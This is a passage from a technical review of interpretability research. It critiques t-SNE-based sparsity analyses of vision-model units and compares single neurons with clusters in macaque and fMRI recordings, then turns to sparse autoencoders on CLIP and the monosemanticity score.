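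$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

The algorithm then moves the points to minimise $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, where $p_{ij}$ combines the probabilities in both directions. Placing two neighbours far apart makes this sum much larger. The exact distance between two images that aren't neighbours has little effect on it, as long as they are not close together on the map.

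The analysis had five steps:

1. Take the five most activating images of each of the 256 neurons and 256 clusters. This gives at most 2,560 images, and fewer if units share images.
2. Compute the LPIPS distance between every two of these images, up to 3.3 million distances.
3. Run t-SNE on the distances with a perplexity of 10.
4. Colour the points by the average colour of the image, by its category label, or by the response of a neuron or cluster.
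5. For each unit, average the distances between its most activating points. A short average distance counts as high sparsity on the manifold. Compare this value with the unit's index.

For step 4, Klindt and colleagues did not use a neuron's activation directly. They defined the response of both kinds of unit by a distance,

$$f_i(x) = e^{-d'/2}, \qquad d' = \frac{d - \text{mean}(d)}{\text{s.d.}(d)}, \qquad d = \|x-\mu_i\|^2,$$

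where $x$ is the list of activations for an image. For a cluster, $\mu_i$ is the centroid. For a neuron, it is a one-hot vector, a list with 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. An image at the average squared distance gets a value of 1. If $d$ is one standard deviation below average the value is 1.65, and if it is four below, 7.4. The 2 in the exponent is a free choice, and Klindt and colleagues note that a smaller number would make the cluster map look even sparser. They used the same number for both kinds of unit.

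The images' average colour largely determined the map's layout. Images with the same label tended to form local groups, but category mattered less. The neurons' responses covered much of the map, while the clusters' responses were concentrated in small areas. In both groups, units whose most activating images were closer together had a higher index. Klindt and colleagues show this relation in scatter plots and call it a correlation, but they give no coefficient in the text. They present the result as evidence for a long-standing hypothesis about neural coding and cite the sparse manifold transform, which inspired the analysis.

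### Two measures of the same five images

The correlation is hard to interpret because both quantities measure how close a unit's most activating images are to each other. The index uses their LPIPS similarity, and the sparsity measure uses their distance, apparently on a t-SNE map made from the same LPIPS distances. If the sparsity measure used the original distances between the same five images, the correlation would be perfect by definition. It is only high or moderate because t-SNE distorts those distances to some degree.

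Such a correlation could appear even if the images were chosen without using any unit's activity. Suppose one set contains a random photograph and four of its ten nearest neighbours, and a second contains another random photograph and four of its thousand nearest. The first set will usually have a higher index, and its images will usually lie closer together on the map. A few hundred sets like these would show a relation between the index and the sparsity measure.

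A proper test needs a measure of interpretability that isn't computed from the distances, such as the human answers from 2023. One could compute each unit's spread from photographs that the participants never saw, then check whether people understood the compact units better. The index is itself a measure of spread, so the evidence that LPIPS predicts human choices supports the newer hypothesis more directly than the map does. The correlation between human accuracy and the LPIPS version of the machine interpretability score also supports it more directly.

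Both measures also depend only on a unit's strongest responses, so unit C in the earlier example would count as sparse. A claim about activity across the whole manifold needs a measure that includes weaker responses, such as the response-weighted distance $D$.

### Comparing clusters with neurons

The coloured maps show responses to all the plotted images. The difference between clusters and neurons looked large on these maps, but the response formula guarantees much of that difference. A cluster's response is highest at its centroid and falls with distance in every direction, so it always has a single peak in activation space. In an early layer, images with similar activations usually have similar colours and patterns. Images near the peak therefore tend to be close in LPIPS distance, and t-SNE will place them together.

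A simple control would replace the centroids with the activations of randomly chosen photographs and keep the rest of the formula. If the maps were equally compact, their compactness would come from measuring the distance to a point, not from the K-means clustering.

For neurons, the same formula has a less obvious effect. The squared distance to the one-hot vector of neuron $i$ is

$$\|x-\mu_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2x_i + 1.$$

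The first term is the sum of the squared activations of all 256 neurons, so the map doesn't show the response of neuron $i$ alone. Suppose every neuron has an activation of 0.1. If an image raises all of them to 0.11, the squared distance grows by 0.52. If it instead doubles only the activation of neuron $i$, to 0.2, the squared distance shrinks by 0.17. A 10% increase across the whole layer therefore changes the squared distance about three times as much as doubling the activation of the neuron that the map is supposed to show. The formula can even rank images in the wrong order. An image that activates only neuron $i$, with a strength of 3, has a squared distance of 4, while an image that activates no neurons has a squared distance of 1 and so counts as activating neuron $i$ more strongly.

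Maps for different neurons would then look alike and rather uniform, because they would all partly show the layer's total activity. Scaling every activation vector to the same length largely removes this problem. With a length of 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2x_i$, which depends only on the neuron's share of the layer's activity. Klindt and colleagues may have done this for the map, since their clustering used cosine similarity, which ignores length, but they do not say so.

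Colouring the map by $x_i$ for a neuron and by the weighted sum $x\cdot\mu_i$ for a cluster would avoid both problems. It would also match the definition of a direction's response in the main part of the paper. Clusters might still be more compact than neurons, but the comparison would then be between two directions instead of between a distance from a centroid and a mixture of one neuron's activation with those of its whole layer.

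### The choice of images and of network

The map contains at most 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, chosen because they activate some unit very strongly. Ordinary images, to which most units respond moderately or not at all, are largely missing. Each cluster also contributes five similar images, selected using its centroid. With a perplexity of 10, each image has about ten effective neighbours, so the other four images from its cluster can make up much of its neighbourhood. The map would therefore tend to show small clumps of images from the same cluster.

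A random sample of photographs, with the most activating images added, would show the manifold better. The choice of images affects the whole layout, because t-SNE places every image relative to the others. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives an extreme example with 400 points that form two clear clusters. Adding a single point at their average destroyed the clusters on the map, because in 2,000 dimensions the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

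In another appendix, Klindt and colleagues repeated the automated version of the human task on a network with random weights. The clusters were already easier to predict than the neurons, and training mainly changed what predicted the responses, from colour to category labels. So this gap in predictability doesn't show that the network learned interpretable directions.

This matters for the suggestion that networks acquire interpretable, compact units as a coding strategy. It does not count against the hypothesis itself, which would apply equally to a unit in an untrained network if people could interpret it. One could test the suggestion by also drawing the map for the untrained network and by clustering the photographs by their raw pixels or average colours. If pixel clusters were as compact as those from the trained network, the result would reflect the structure of CIFAR-10 and be little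 evidence about neural coding. This is a serious possibility because average colour explained so much of the layout.

### What t-SNE preserves and distorts

Even with better units and a better sample of images, distance on a t-SNE map is a poor measure of spread. The method adjusts distances to how densely the points lie, giving each image its own width $\sigma_i$. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and both came out about the same size. A unit for nearly identical pictures of blue sky could therefore look as spread out as one for varied street scenes. Wattenberg and colleagues also showed that distances between well-separated clusters may mean nothing, and that even random noise forms clumps at a perplexity of 2. The 2023 analysis used a perplexity of 10, which is within the usual range of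 5 to 50, but the clumps in random noise are a reason to repeat the analysis with other values.

A stronger result from Bergam and colleagues is that adding the same constant $C$ to all the squared distances between images leaves the possible t-SNE maps unchanged. Every term in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ gains a factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. For example, if two images are at squared distances of 1 and 4 from a third, one is twice as far away as the other. After adding 100 to both, the distances are 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of 1.5%. A reader therefore can't tell whether a map with sharply separated groups came from images that form tight groups or from images that are almost equally far from each other. The order of the distances is still right, but a unit that looks compact may have top images that are only slightly more alike than random ones.

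Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE limits how far an outlier can lie from the other points on the map, however far away it is in the data. In large datasets, the gap between the outlier and the other points cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of those points, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2 times. Among 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the honest ones, while principal components analysis kept most of the fraudulent users apart. If four of a unit's top images show dogs and the fifth shows a bridge, t-SNE could similarly place the bridge much too close to the dogs.

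Small groups of points, such as a unit's five top images, are especially vulnerable to distortion. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter examined maps of cells based on gene activity. They found 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were equally far from each other. These distances were short in some groups and long in others, but both kinds of group were equally spread out on a map made with UMAP, a method closely related to t-SNE.

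UMAP starts from a graph that connects each point to its nearest neighbours. Like t-SNE, it pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart, but it pulls more strongly, which makes clusters tighter and easier to see. Bergam and colleagues found that adding a constant to the squared distances changes a UMAP map slightly, mostly by moving the clusters around. The clusters looked just as clear, so switching to UMAP would not solve the problem.

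Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data. To illustrate, they built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant, and by their measures it preserved the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that those measures test only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours predicted its type with more than 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% for principal components analysis and for the elephant. Fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the data were still among its ten nearest on the map, but the new neighbours were mostly of the same type.

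The two sides disagree about whether the maps are useful for exploration, but neither recommends using them for quantitative analysis. A review by 21 specialists, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), gives the same advice and recommends treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test on the original data. By this standard, the coloured maps of Klindt and colleagues are a reasonable way to look for patterns, and a unit whose top images fall into one or two clumps is worth examining further. But averaging distances on the map and correlating the averages with the index goes beyond what the map can support.

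This kind of use is common. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, by Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), reviewed 136 papers, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They judged both methods suitable for identifying neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances and densities. Many papers used them to judge distances and densities anyway, and more than 40% gave no reason for their choice of method. The judgement about outliers comes largely from a study of how well people read the maps, and it conflicts with the fraud example.

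In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024), Liu, Ma and Zhong argue that many interpretations of t-SNE and UMAP plots as pictures of a manifold are inaccurate, because these methods don't define a fixed map from the original space to the plane. They only position the images in the dataset, and a photograph's position can change when others are added. A t-SNE plot of 2,560 images is therefore not a flattened version of the natural image manifold.

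### Spread in the original distances

The simplest remedy is to measure each unit's spread directly from the LPIPS distances and use the map only to illustrate the result. Klindt and colleagues could have done this, because they had already computed all the distances before running t-SNE. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that shows where a t-SNE or UMAP plot distorts distances.

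Distances in the original space can also mislead, because in spaces with many dimensions most distances tend to be nearly equal and the differences between them can be mostly noise. De Bodt and colleagues show this with 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia. A method designed to preserve all the distances blurred the topics together, while t-SNE and UMAP, which concentrate on neighbours, separated the paragraphs into recognisable topics. If LPIPS distances between photographs behave in the same way, the average distance between a unit's images could be almost the same for an interpretable unit as for a meaningless one.

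One could therefore replace each distance by its rank among the distances between randomly chosen photographs. A spread of 0.05 would then mean that, on average, 5% of random pairs are more alike than two of the unit's images. This makes units comparable and doesn't involve a map. But ranks, like t-SNE, stay the same if one adds a constant to every squared distance, so one would also need to report the raw distances. Repeating this with a different similarity measure would show whether a unit is compact only by colour and texture or also by category.

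### One neuron, two regions

An average distance also doesn't show how a unit's images are arranged, even if it is measured well. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a late layer of Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet, that responds most strongly to rolls of toilet paper and to the faces of one breed of dog. On a UMAP map, these images form two separate groups. Each group is easy to describe, and the unit is polysemantic only because it responds to both.

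Suppose images within a group are 0.2 apart and images from different groups are 0.8 apart. If a unit's top five images are three toilet rolls and two dogs, four pairs are within a group and six are between groups, so the average distance is 0.56. A second unit whose top images are all 0.56 apart has the same average, but its images don't form such groups, and a person might not find anything they have in common. The two units need different explanations, and someone who recognised the toilet rolls and dogs could predict many of the first unit's responses.

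Five images may also be too few to reveal a second group. If the neuron's strongest images are equally likely to show toilet rolls or dogs, the chance that all five show the same thing is 1 in 16. If 80% of them show toilet rolls, the chance rises to about one in three. Such a neuron could easily get an excellent interpretability index.

O'Mahony and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron and looked for groups among them in the original space, where each image is described by its activations on all 2,048 channels in the layer. They measured the distances between images, and an algorithm merged nearby images into larger groups until the remaining groups were farther apart than a chosen threshold. They used k-means on the same distances to help remove outliers, and averaged each remaining group to get a new direction. They used UMAP only to illustrate the groups.

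The illustrations look cleaner than the full data because they leave out the outliers. For another neuron, which responds to apples and to sports scenes, 52 of its 100 strongest images remained. The two groups are real in the sense that, in the original distances, images were much closer to others in their own group than to those in the other group. But nearly half of the neuron's strongest images are in neither plotted group, and describing it as an "apple and sports" unit ignores them.

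O'Mahony and colleagues tested the new directions by showing eight people images that strongly activated one direction, along with an intruder image from another. The participants always found the intruder and agreed with 97% of the proposed labels. This is encouraging evidence that splitting a neuron's images by region gives interpretable units, but it is limited because three of the eight participants were experts and the images came from only the first eight neurons in the layer.

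The number of regions depends on how one defines similarity between images. *DUNE* (2026) treats two images as similar if the same units in the preceding layer caused the neuron to respond, and groups them with a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses the image-recognition model CLIP to describe each neuron's 50 most activating images, then draws a UMAP map with one point per neuron. This gives an overview of a whole network, but the map can't show two separate regions for a neuron that responds to both toilet rolls and dogs.

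The distance threshold also affects how many groups a neuron's images form. One neuron in the study by O'Mahony and colleagues responds to underwater scenes, some of which show scuba divers. At a threshold of 15, the images form two groups, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of divers. Above 17, they form a single group. Both descriptions are sensible, and O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may help to think of concepts as varying continuously instead of as separate items, each with its own neuron.

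## Face-area neurons and fMRI voxels compared with clusters of activity

Klindt and colleagues also applied their clustering method to brain recordings, to test whether combinations of neurons are more interpretable than single neurons there too. They used three existing datasets: recordings from an object area and from a face area in macaques, and fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. As with the network, they used the K-means cluster centres as directions.

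The t-SNE map covers only the vision model, so the recordings are only indirect evidence about how widely a unit's responses spread over the manifold. They do help to decide which directions in brain activity are interpretable.

The test was again the automated two-choice task, in which a unit counts as predictable if the model usually picks the image that activates it more. Harder trials used images from a narrower band of the unit's responses, and the hardest used images from around the middle of its responses.

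### Faces, keyboard keys and round objects

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken and colleagues studied 449 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that were shown 447 faces and 932 other objects. They concluded that face cells encode general properties of objects, and that a cell's most activating images give an incomplete picture of it. For example, a cell whose top images are all faces might respond to roundness, and its weaker responses to clocks and apples would reveal this.

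Klindt and colleagues found that clusters were more predictable than single sites in this dataset, by a margin that was, if anything, larger than in the network. They compared images by colour, LPIPS and label. The labels distinguished only three groups, so two quite different objects could fall in the same category. Some clusters had an obvious theme, such as faces, keyboard keys, round objects or written characters.

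Part of this advantage may come from noise, which the network didn't have. A neuron's firing varies between viewings of the same image, so some of its top images rank there by chance. A cluster's response combines all 449 sites, so much of the noise averages out. Suppose 100 neurons encode the same feature, and half of each neuron's variance is independent noise. Each neuron has a correlation of 0.71 with the feature, while their average has a correlation of 0.995, so the average is much more predictable even though every neuron encodes only that feature. A fairer test would compare clusters with other weighted sums of the same sites, or with neurons averaged over many more repetitions.

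Klindt and colleagues suggest that the brain may use superposition, but finding directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons doesn't establish this. For example, one neuron might respond to the sum of an object's brightness and size, and another to the difference. Neither neuron is easy to interpret, but adding and subtracting their responses recovers both features. This is not superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that evidence for a linear representation doesn't always establish superposition. Counting features wouldn't settle the question either, because the electrodes reached only a tiny fraction of the neurons in the area.

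More recent recordings complicate the idea that face cells use one general code. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and analysed the responses in 20-millisecond windows. They fitted each cell's preferred axis, the direction in a deep network's feature space along which the cell's response increases, once with faces and once with objects. The two axes agreed between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared. Then the face axis changed abruptly, and in 62% of the cells in one face area it reversed along the two main dimensions. Responses to faces also became sparser, and neither change occurred for objects.

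The clustering ignores such changes because it uses one number per site and image. If a cell responds to three faces with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 at first and 1, 2 and 3 later, its total response to each face is 4, which hides both preferences. Some neurons may therefore look uninterpretable only because the analysis averages over time.

### Single neurons and the factors of a face

The second dataset had already led other researchers to the opposite conclusion, that single neurons are the meaningful units. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, analysed the responses of 159 neurons in AM, a macaque face area, to 2,100 photographs of faces. They compared the neurons with the latents of a beta-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image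 from them. During training it minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta \sum_k \mathrm{KL}_k,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_k$ measures how far the distribution of latent $k$ for a given image departs from a fixed bell curve. A latent that carries no information about the image adds nothing to this penalty. A larger $\beta$ puts more pressure on the network to use few latents and to keep them independent. In practice the latents often come to represent separate factors, such as age, hairstyle or smiling. Researchers call such a representation disentangled.

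Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to label the 11 latents of one model, choosing from 17 options. On average, 32% agreed on a latent's label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% for the least clear latent to 70.5% for the clearest.

To compare latents with neurons, they predicted each neuron's response from the latents, using a regression that favours few non-zero weights. If $p_k$ is the share of the total weight that falls on latent $k$, and there are $K$ latents, the neuron's alignment score is

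$$1 + \frac{\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}.$$

The score is 1 if one latent has all the weight and 0 if all the latents have equal weight. With ten latents, a neuron that depends equally on two of them scores 0.70. The score does not measure how well the latents predict the neuron.

Single neurons aligned better with the latents of beta-VAEs than with the units of any other model Higgins and colleagues tested, including a deep face-recognition network and a handcrafted model of faces. For example, one neuron followed a latent for gender and another a latent for smiling. Across 400 beta-VAEs, the better a model separated the factors, the better its latents aligned with single neurons (correlation 0.96). Random models with equally sparse weights scored lower, so sparseness alone doesn't explain the result.

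The most important control replaced the neurons with linear combinations of them. The combinations contained much the same information, but their alignment with the latents fell almost to the level of the random models. If the neurons had been arbitrary mixtures of the factors, mixing them again should have changed the alignment little.

The neurons in this account are interpretable even though each responds to many faces. A neuron that follows the smiling latent responds gradually more strongly as a smile broadens, so it resembles unit C on the line more than unit A. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* recounts that Chang and Tsao had earlier described face neurons as responding in proportion to a face's position along one of about 50 shared axes.

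Studies of people have found similar gradual responses. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that 41% of visually responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, and 44% in the right, followed an axis in a deep network's feature space. One channel's response changed steadily from natural to artificial objects. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, applied disentangled models to fMRI responses to faces. Raters could interpret most of the latents, and the latents together predicted the responses well.

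### The same neurons, clustered

Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the 159 neurons and again found that clusters were more predictable than neurons at every level of difficulty. The photographs were in greyscale and had no category labels, so this time the researchers compared images only by brightness and LPIPS.

Both measures may underrate neurons like those Higgins and colleagues describe. Nine broadly smiling faces can differ in age, hairstyle and head shape, so LPIPS might rate them as hardly more alike than nine random faces, although a person would notice the smiles. The faces in a cluster produced similar activity across all 159 neurons, so they probably resemble each other in several ways.

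Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) later discussed this weakness of pairwise similarity in *From superposition to sparse codes*, using the set "apple, orange, android". The odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. People infer the topic from all the examples together, but a fixed score for each pair can't change with the topic.

In a second analysis, Klindt and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing both neurons and clusters with 400 beta-VAEs. The clusters tended to score higher than the neurons on both the alignment score and a measure based on how strongly each unit correlates with its best-matching latent. In the model that separated the factors best, the units that correlated most strongly with a single latent were also the most predictable by LPIPS.

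The two studies are compatible. Higgins and colleagues showed that individual neurons align with the factors better than linear recombinations of those neurons do. Klindt and colleagues showed that a particular set of combinations, chosen by K-means, aligns better than the neurons. Noise could again explain some of the clusters' advantage, because a noisy neuron correlates less with its latent even if it encodes nothing else.

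The dataset also contains only faces, so a neuron's responses might be widely spread within it but still compact among photographs of all kinds.

### Voxels across people and scanning sessions

The third dataset comes from *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Allen et al., 2022). Eight people each saw 9,000 to 10,000 natural images over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. The units are voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. Each voxel's signal pools the activity of many neurons over time, so comparing voxels with clusters of activity means comparing two ways of combining neural activity. An uninterpretable voxel is therefore not evidence against interpretable neurons.

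In the first participant, clusters were more predictable than voxels in every brain area. In early areas such as V1, their advantage tended to be larger when Klindt and colleagues compared images by colour, and in areas selective for faces and bodies, it was larger for category labels. This pattern fits what is known about these areas, but noise reduction could also explain it, since averaging out noise makes whatever an area encodes easier to detect.

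Klindt and colleagues then tested whether clusters transfer from one person's brain to another's. They used responses to 1,000 images to find the best-matching voxels in different people. To transfer a cluster, they took the images that belonged to it in the first person and averaged the second person's activity over the same images. Clusters matched better than voxels across people, and also across two sessions with the same person, based on 88 images that appeared in both sessions.

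This result is weaker than it looks if the same images are used both to transfer the clusters and to compare their responses, and Klindt and colleagues don't mention separate test images. Suppose the activity of 1,000 voxels is pure noise in both sessions, and a cluster contains five of the 88 images. In each session, the cluster's centre is the average of the five noisy patterns, so each of the five has a correlation of about 0.45 with it because it is part of the average. The other 83 patterns have correlations near zero. The cluster would therefore appear to respond to the same five images in both sessions, although the recordings are unrelated. Defining the clusters on some of the shared images and comparing responses on the rest would remove this effect.

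In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (2023), Roth and Merriam found that the differences between the activity patterns for different images stayed much the same across sessions. This also makes it plausible that patterns are more stable than voxels.

### Privileged axes

If single units were arbitrary mixtures of the features that matter, we would not expect the units in one brain to match those in another better than random mixtures would. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this on several kinds of brain recordings and on deep networks. For each unit in one system, they found the unit in another system whose responses correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on new stimuli. They repeated this after randomly rotating the second system's activity, which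 replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units but preserves the distances between activity patterns.

For example, suppose two people each have one voxel that responds to faces and one that responds to places, and the two responses are uncorrelated and equally variable. The voxels match perfectly across the two people, with a correlation of 1. Rotating one person's activity by 45 degrees turns that person's voxels into a sum and a difference of the face and place responses. The best match for each voxel then has a correlation of 0.71. Standard methods of comparing brains and networks don't detect this change because they are designed to be insensitive to rotation, as Khosla and Williams (2023) note in *Soft Matching Distance*.

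Khosla and colleagues found that the original axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks. They also found that representations along these axes use fewer active neurons than those along rotated axes. In the example, a picture of a face activates one of the original voxels but both of the rotated ones. This links single units to population sparseness, but it doesn't show that the images that activate a unit lie close together.

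Random rotations also provide the comparison that the cluster studies lack. A rotated axis combines all the units, as a cluster does, so if noise is similar and independent across units, comparing individual units with rotated axes favors neither.

These results support single units over random combinations, but they don't rule out better combinations. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested both random and optimized combinations by matching units in 12 language models to fMRI voxels from people who read the same sentences. In two experiments, the average correlation was 0.065 and 0.071 for the models' own units, and 0.054 and 0.052 after a random rotation. Rotations optimized by an algorithm matched the voxels better than the original units did. If visual cortex is similar, Higgins and colleagues, Khosla and colleagues,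 and Klindt and colleagues could all be right.

De Varda and colleagues also distinguish whether an axis recurs across systems from whether anyone can name what it represents, since either can be true without the other. The consistency that Khosla and colleagues found is evidence of recurrence. With voxels, it may also reflect anatomy more than the behaviour of single neurons. If neighbouring neurons have similar preferences, a voxel will show their shared preference regardless of how each neuron behaves.

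One proposed reason for privileged axes is that each neuron applies a threshold to its input. Setting negative values to zero acts on each unit separately, so it treats units differently from other directions. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes a direct test of whether such axes improve performance. Researchers train networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while pushing their units towards or away from those of a reference network. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives privileged axes from the constraints of the task.

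Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues now suggest that the brain may balance sparse, privileged axes with distributed codes. They ask why population codes are common in motor control but seem rarer in visual areas.

### Sparse codes learned from recordings

K-means assigns each image to one cluster, but a photograph usually contains several things. Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders allow several latents to be active at once, so they suit natural images better. Whether they can recover features from a recording depends on how many units it contains. By a version of the compressed sensing rule mentioned earlier, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues use, recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ possible ones takes roughly

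$$M > K \log (N/K)$$

units, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 possible features, of which 20 are active for each image, this gives 124 units, fewer than the 159 neurons in the face dataset. With 50 active features it gives 265. The rule assumes that the units combine the features linearly and ignores noise, so real recordings would need more.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. It uses this model partly because researchers understand the preferences of neurons in early visual areas fairly well and can check the latents against them. However, the autoencoder decomposes the transformer's activity, so a meaningful latent shows what the transformer has extracted from the recordings, which may differ from what any neuron or group of neurons encodes. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning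 Model and The Brain* (2025) also uses sparse autoencoders to relate deep networks to the brain.

No published study appears to have measured whether latents learned from visual recordings are local on the manifold of natural images. The fMRI dataset is large enough to test this. One could train a sparse autoencoder on a person's responses to half of the photographs, then compute the response-weighted distance $D$ of each latent on the other half, using a similarity measure that doesn't depend on the recordings. Computing $D$ for single voxels and randomly rotated axes would show whether the latents are more local than either.

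## Sparse autoencoders on image models and the monosemanticity score

Most of the studies so far compared units without changing their sparsity, to test whether the sparser ones were easier to interpret. A correlation between sparsity and interpretability can have other causes, such as a unit's depth in the network. Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test because researchers can set how many latents may be active for an image and see how the latents change.

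### Recovering features from a mixture

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that imposing sparsity helps. Suppose there are $N$ features in the world, and a list $z$ records how strongly each is present in an image. At most $K$ entries of $z$ are non-zero. A network turns the image into a list $y$ of $M$ activations. The first step of the argument is that the activations depend linearly on the features,

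$$y = \Phi z,$$

where each column of $\Phi$ is the direction of one feature. The second step is to recover $z$ from $y$ by sparse coding. The third is to measure how interpretable the recovered features are, since nobody knows the true ones.

If there are more features than activations, infinitely many lists $z$ give the same $y$. In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represent a horse, a car and a cat with directions 120 degrees apart, which add up to zero. A cat and a car, each with strength 1, therefore produce the same activations as a cat and a car, each with strength 2, plus a horse with strength 1. If strengths can't be negative, the solution with the least total activity is the correct one, a cat and a car. But if all three are present with strength 1, the activations cancel and the solution with the least total activity is an empty image, so recovery fails.

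Compressed sensing theory generalises this example. By the rule given earlier, sparse coding can recover the features with high probability if $M$ exceeds $K \log(N/K)$ times some constant. If the constant is 1, 768 activations are enough to recover about 130 active features out of 49,152. The true constant may be larger, so 130 is only a rough estimate.

The evidence for linearity is limited. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues added a network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten such examples, the resemblance was significantly above a baseline, while sums of the images' pixel values showed no such effect. They also cite a theorem by Reizinger and others that a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents the variables behind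 its images up to a linear transformation.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that that theorem doesn't quite fit the rest of the argument. It assumes as many activations as features, but superposition means there are more features than activations. It also assumes that all the variables are active at once, while compressed sensing needs most of them to be zero. Compressed sensing takes $\Phi$ as known, but sparse coding has to learn it from the activations. A plain sum also doesn't record which property belongs to which object, so a blue triangle with a red square would give the same sum as a red triangle with a blue square.

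The theory requires population sparseness, meaning that few features are active in each image. It doesn't imply that people can interpret the features, or that the images containing a feature lie close together. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues separately assume that the true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them.

Even if all the assumptions hold, a sparse autoencoder may not find the right solution. Sparse coding searches for the best activities for each image, but a simple autoencoder's encoder only takes one weighted sum per latent and applies a threshold. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that such encoders fall short of optimal recovery. In the three-feature example, a cat latent should respond with 1 to a cat alone, to a cat with a car and to a cat with a horse. A weighted sum that gives 1 for the cat alone and treats the other two features alike gives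 0.5 for each pair. The only weights and threshold that give 1 in all three cases make the latent respond with 1 to every image, even one with only a car.

An encoder with an extra layer can avoid this limit. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues report that such encoders recover features better and produce more interpretable latents. They suggest that poor recovery may also explain why autoencoders trained on different models don't always find the same features.

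### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions. They trained separate autoencoders on its activations after four of its layers and on its final output, using images from ImageNet. If $v$ is the list of activations for an image, the latents $\phi$ and the reconstruction $\hat v$ are

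$$\phi = \sigma\big(W_{enc}^{\top}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{dec}^{\top}\phi + b,$$

where $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. Each latent has its own column of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it responds, and its own row of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the reconstruction. These rows are the dictionary elements.

The original sparse coding model penalised activity, which also makes the remaining activities too small. Pach and colleagues instead used BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the largest activities in a batch of images. An average of $K$ latents per image stay active, and complicated images can use more than simple ones. $K$ was 20 in most experiments. The total number of latents ranged from the number of CLIP activations (a width of 1) to 64 times as many.

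They also tried a Matryoshka version, which divides the latents into nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. This encourages the first latents to represent broad features and leaves finer distinctions to the later ones. On CLIP's final output, which has 768 activations, the groups in the narrowest version were the first 48, 144 and 336 latents, and all 768.

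With 20 active latents, the autoencoders reproduced between 64% and 79% of the variance of CLIP's activations, depending on the layer, width and version. The scores below don't cover whatever CLIP represents in the remaining variance, because no latent captures it.

### A score based on all pairs of images

To measure how clear a latent is, Pach and colleagues introduced the monosemanticity score (MS). The calculation has five steps:

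1. Pass the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through another network, usually DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. Its output for an image is a list of numbers called an embedding.
2. For each pair of images, compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of their embeddings. This is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
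4. Give each pair of images a weight, the product of the two rescaled activations $\tilde a_n \tilde a_m$.
5. Average the similarities over all pairs, using these weights.

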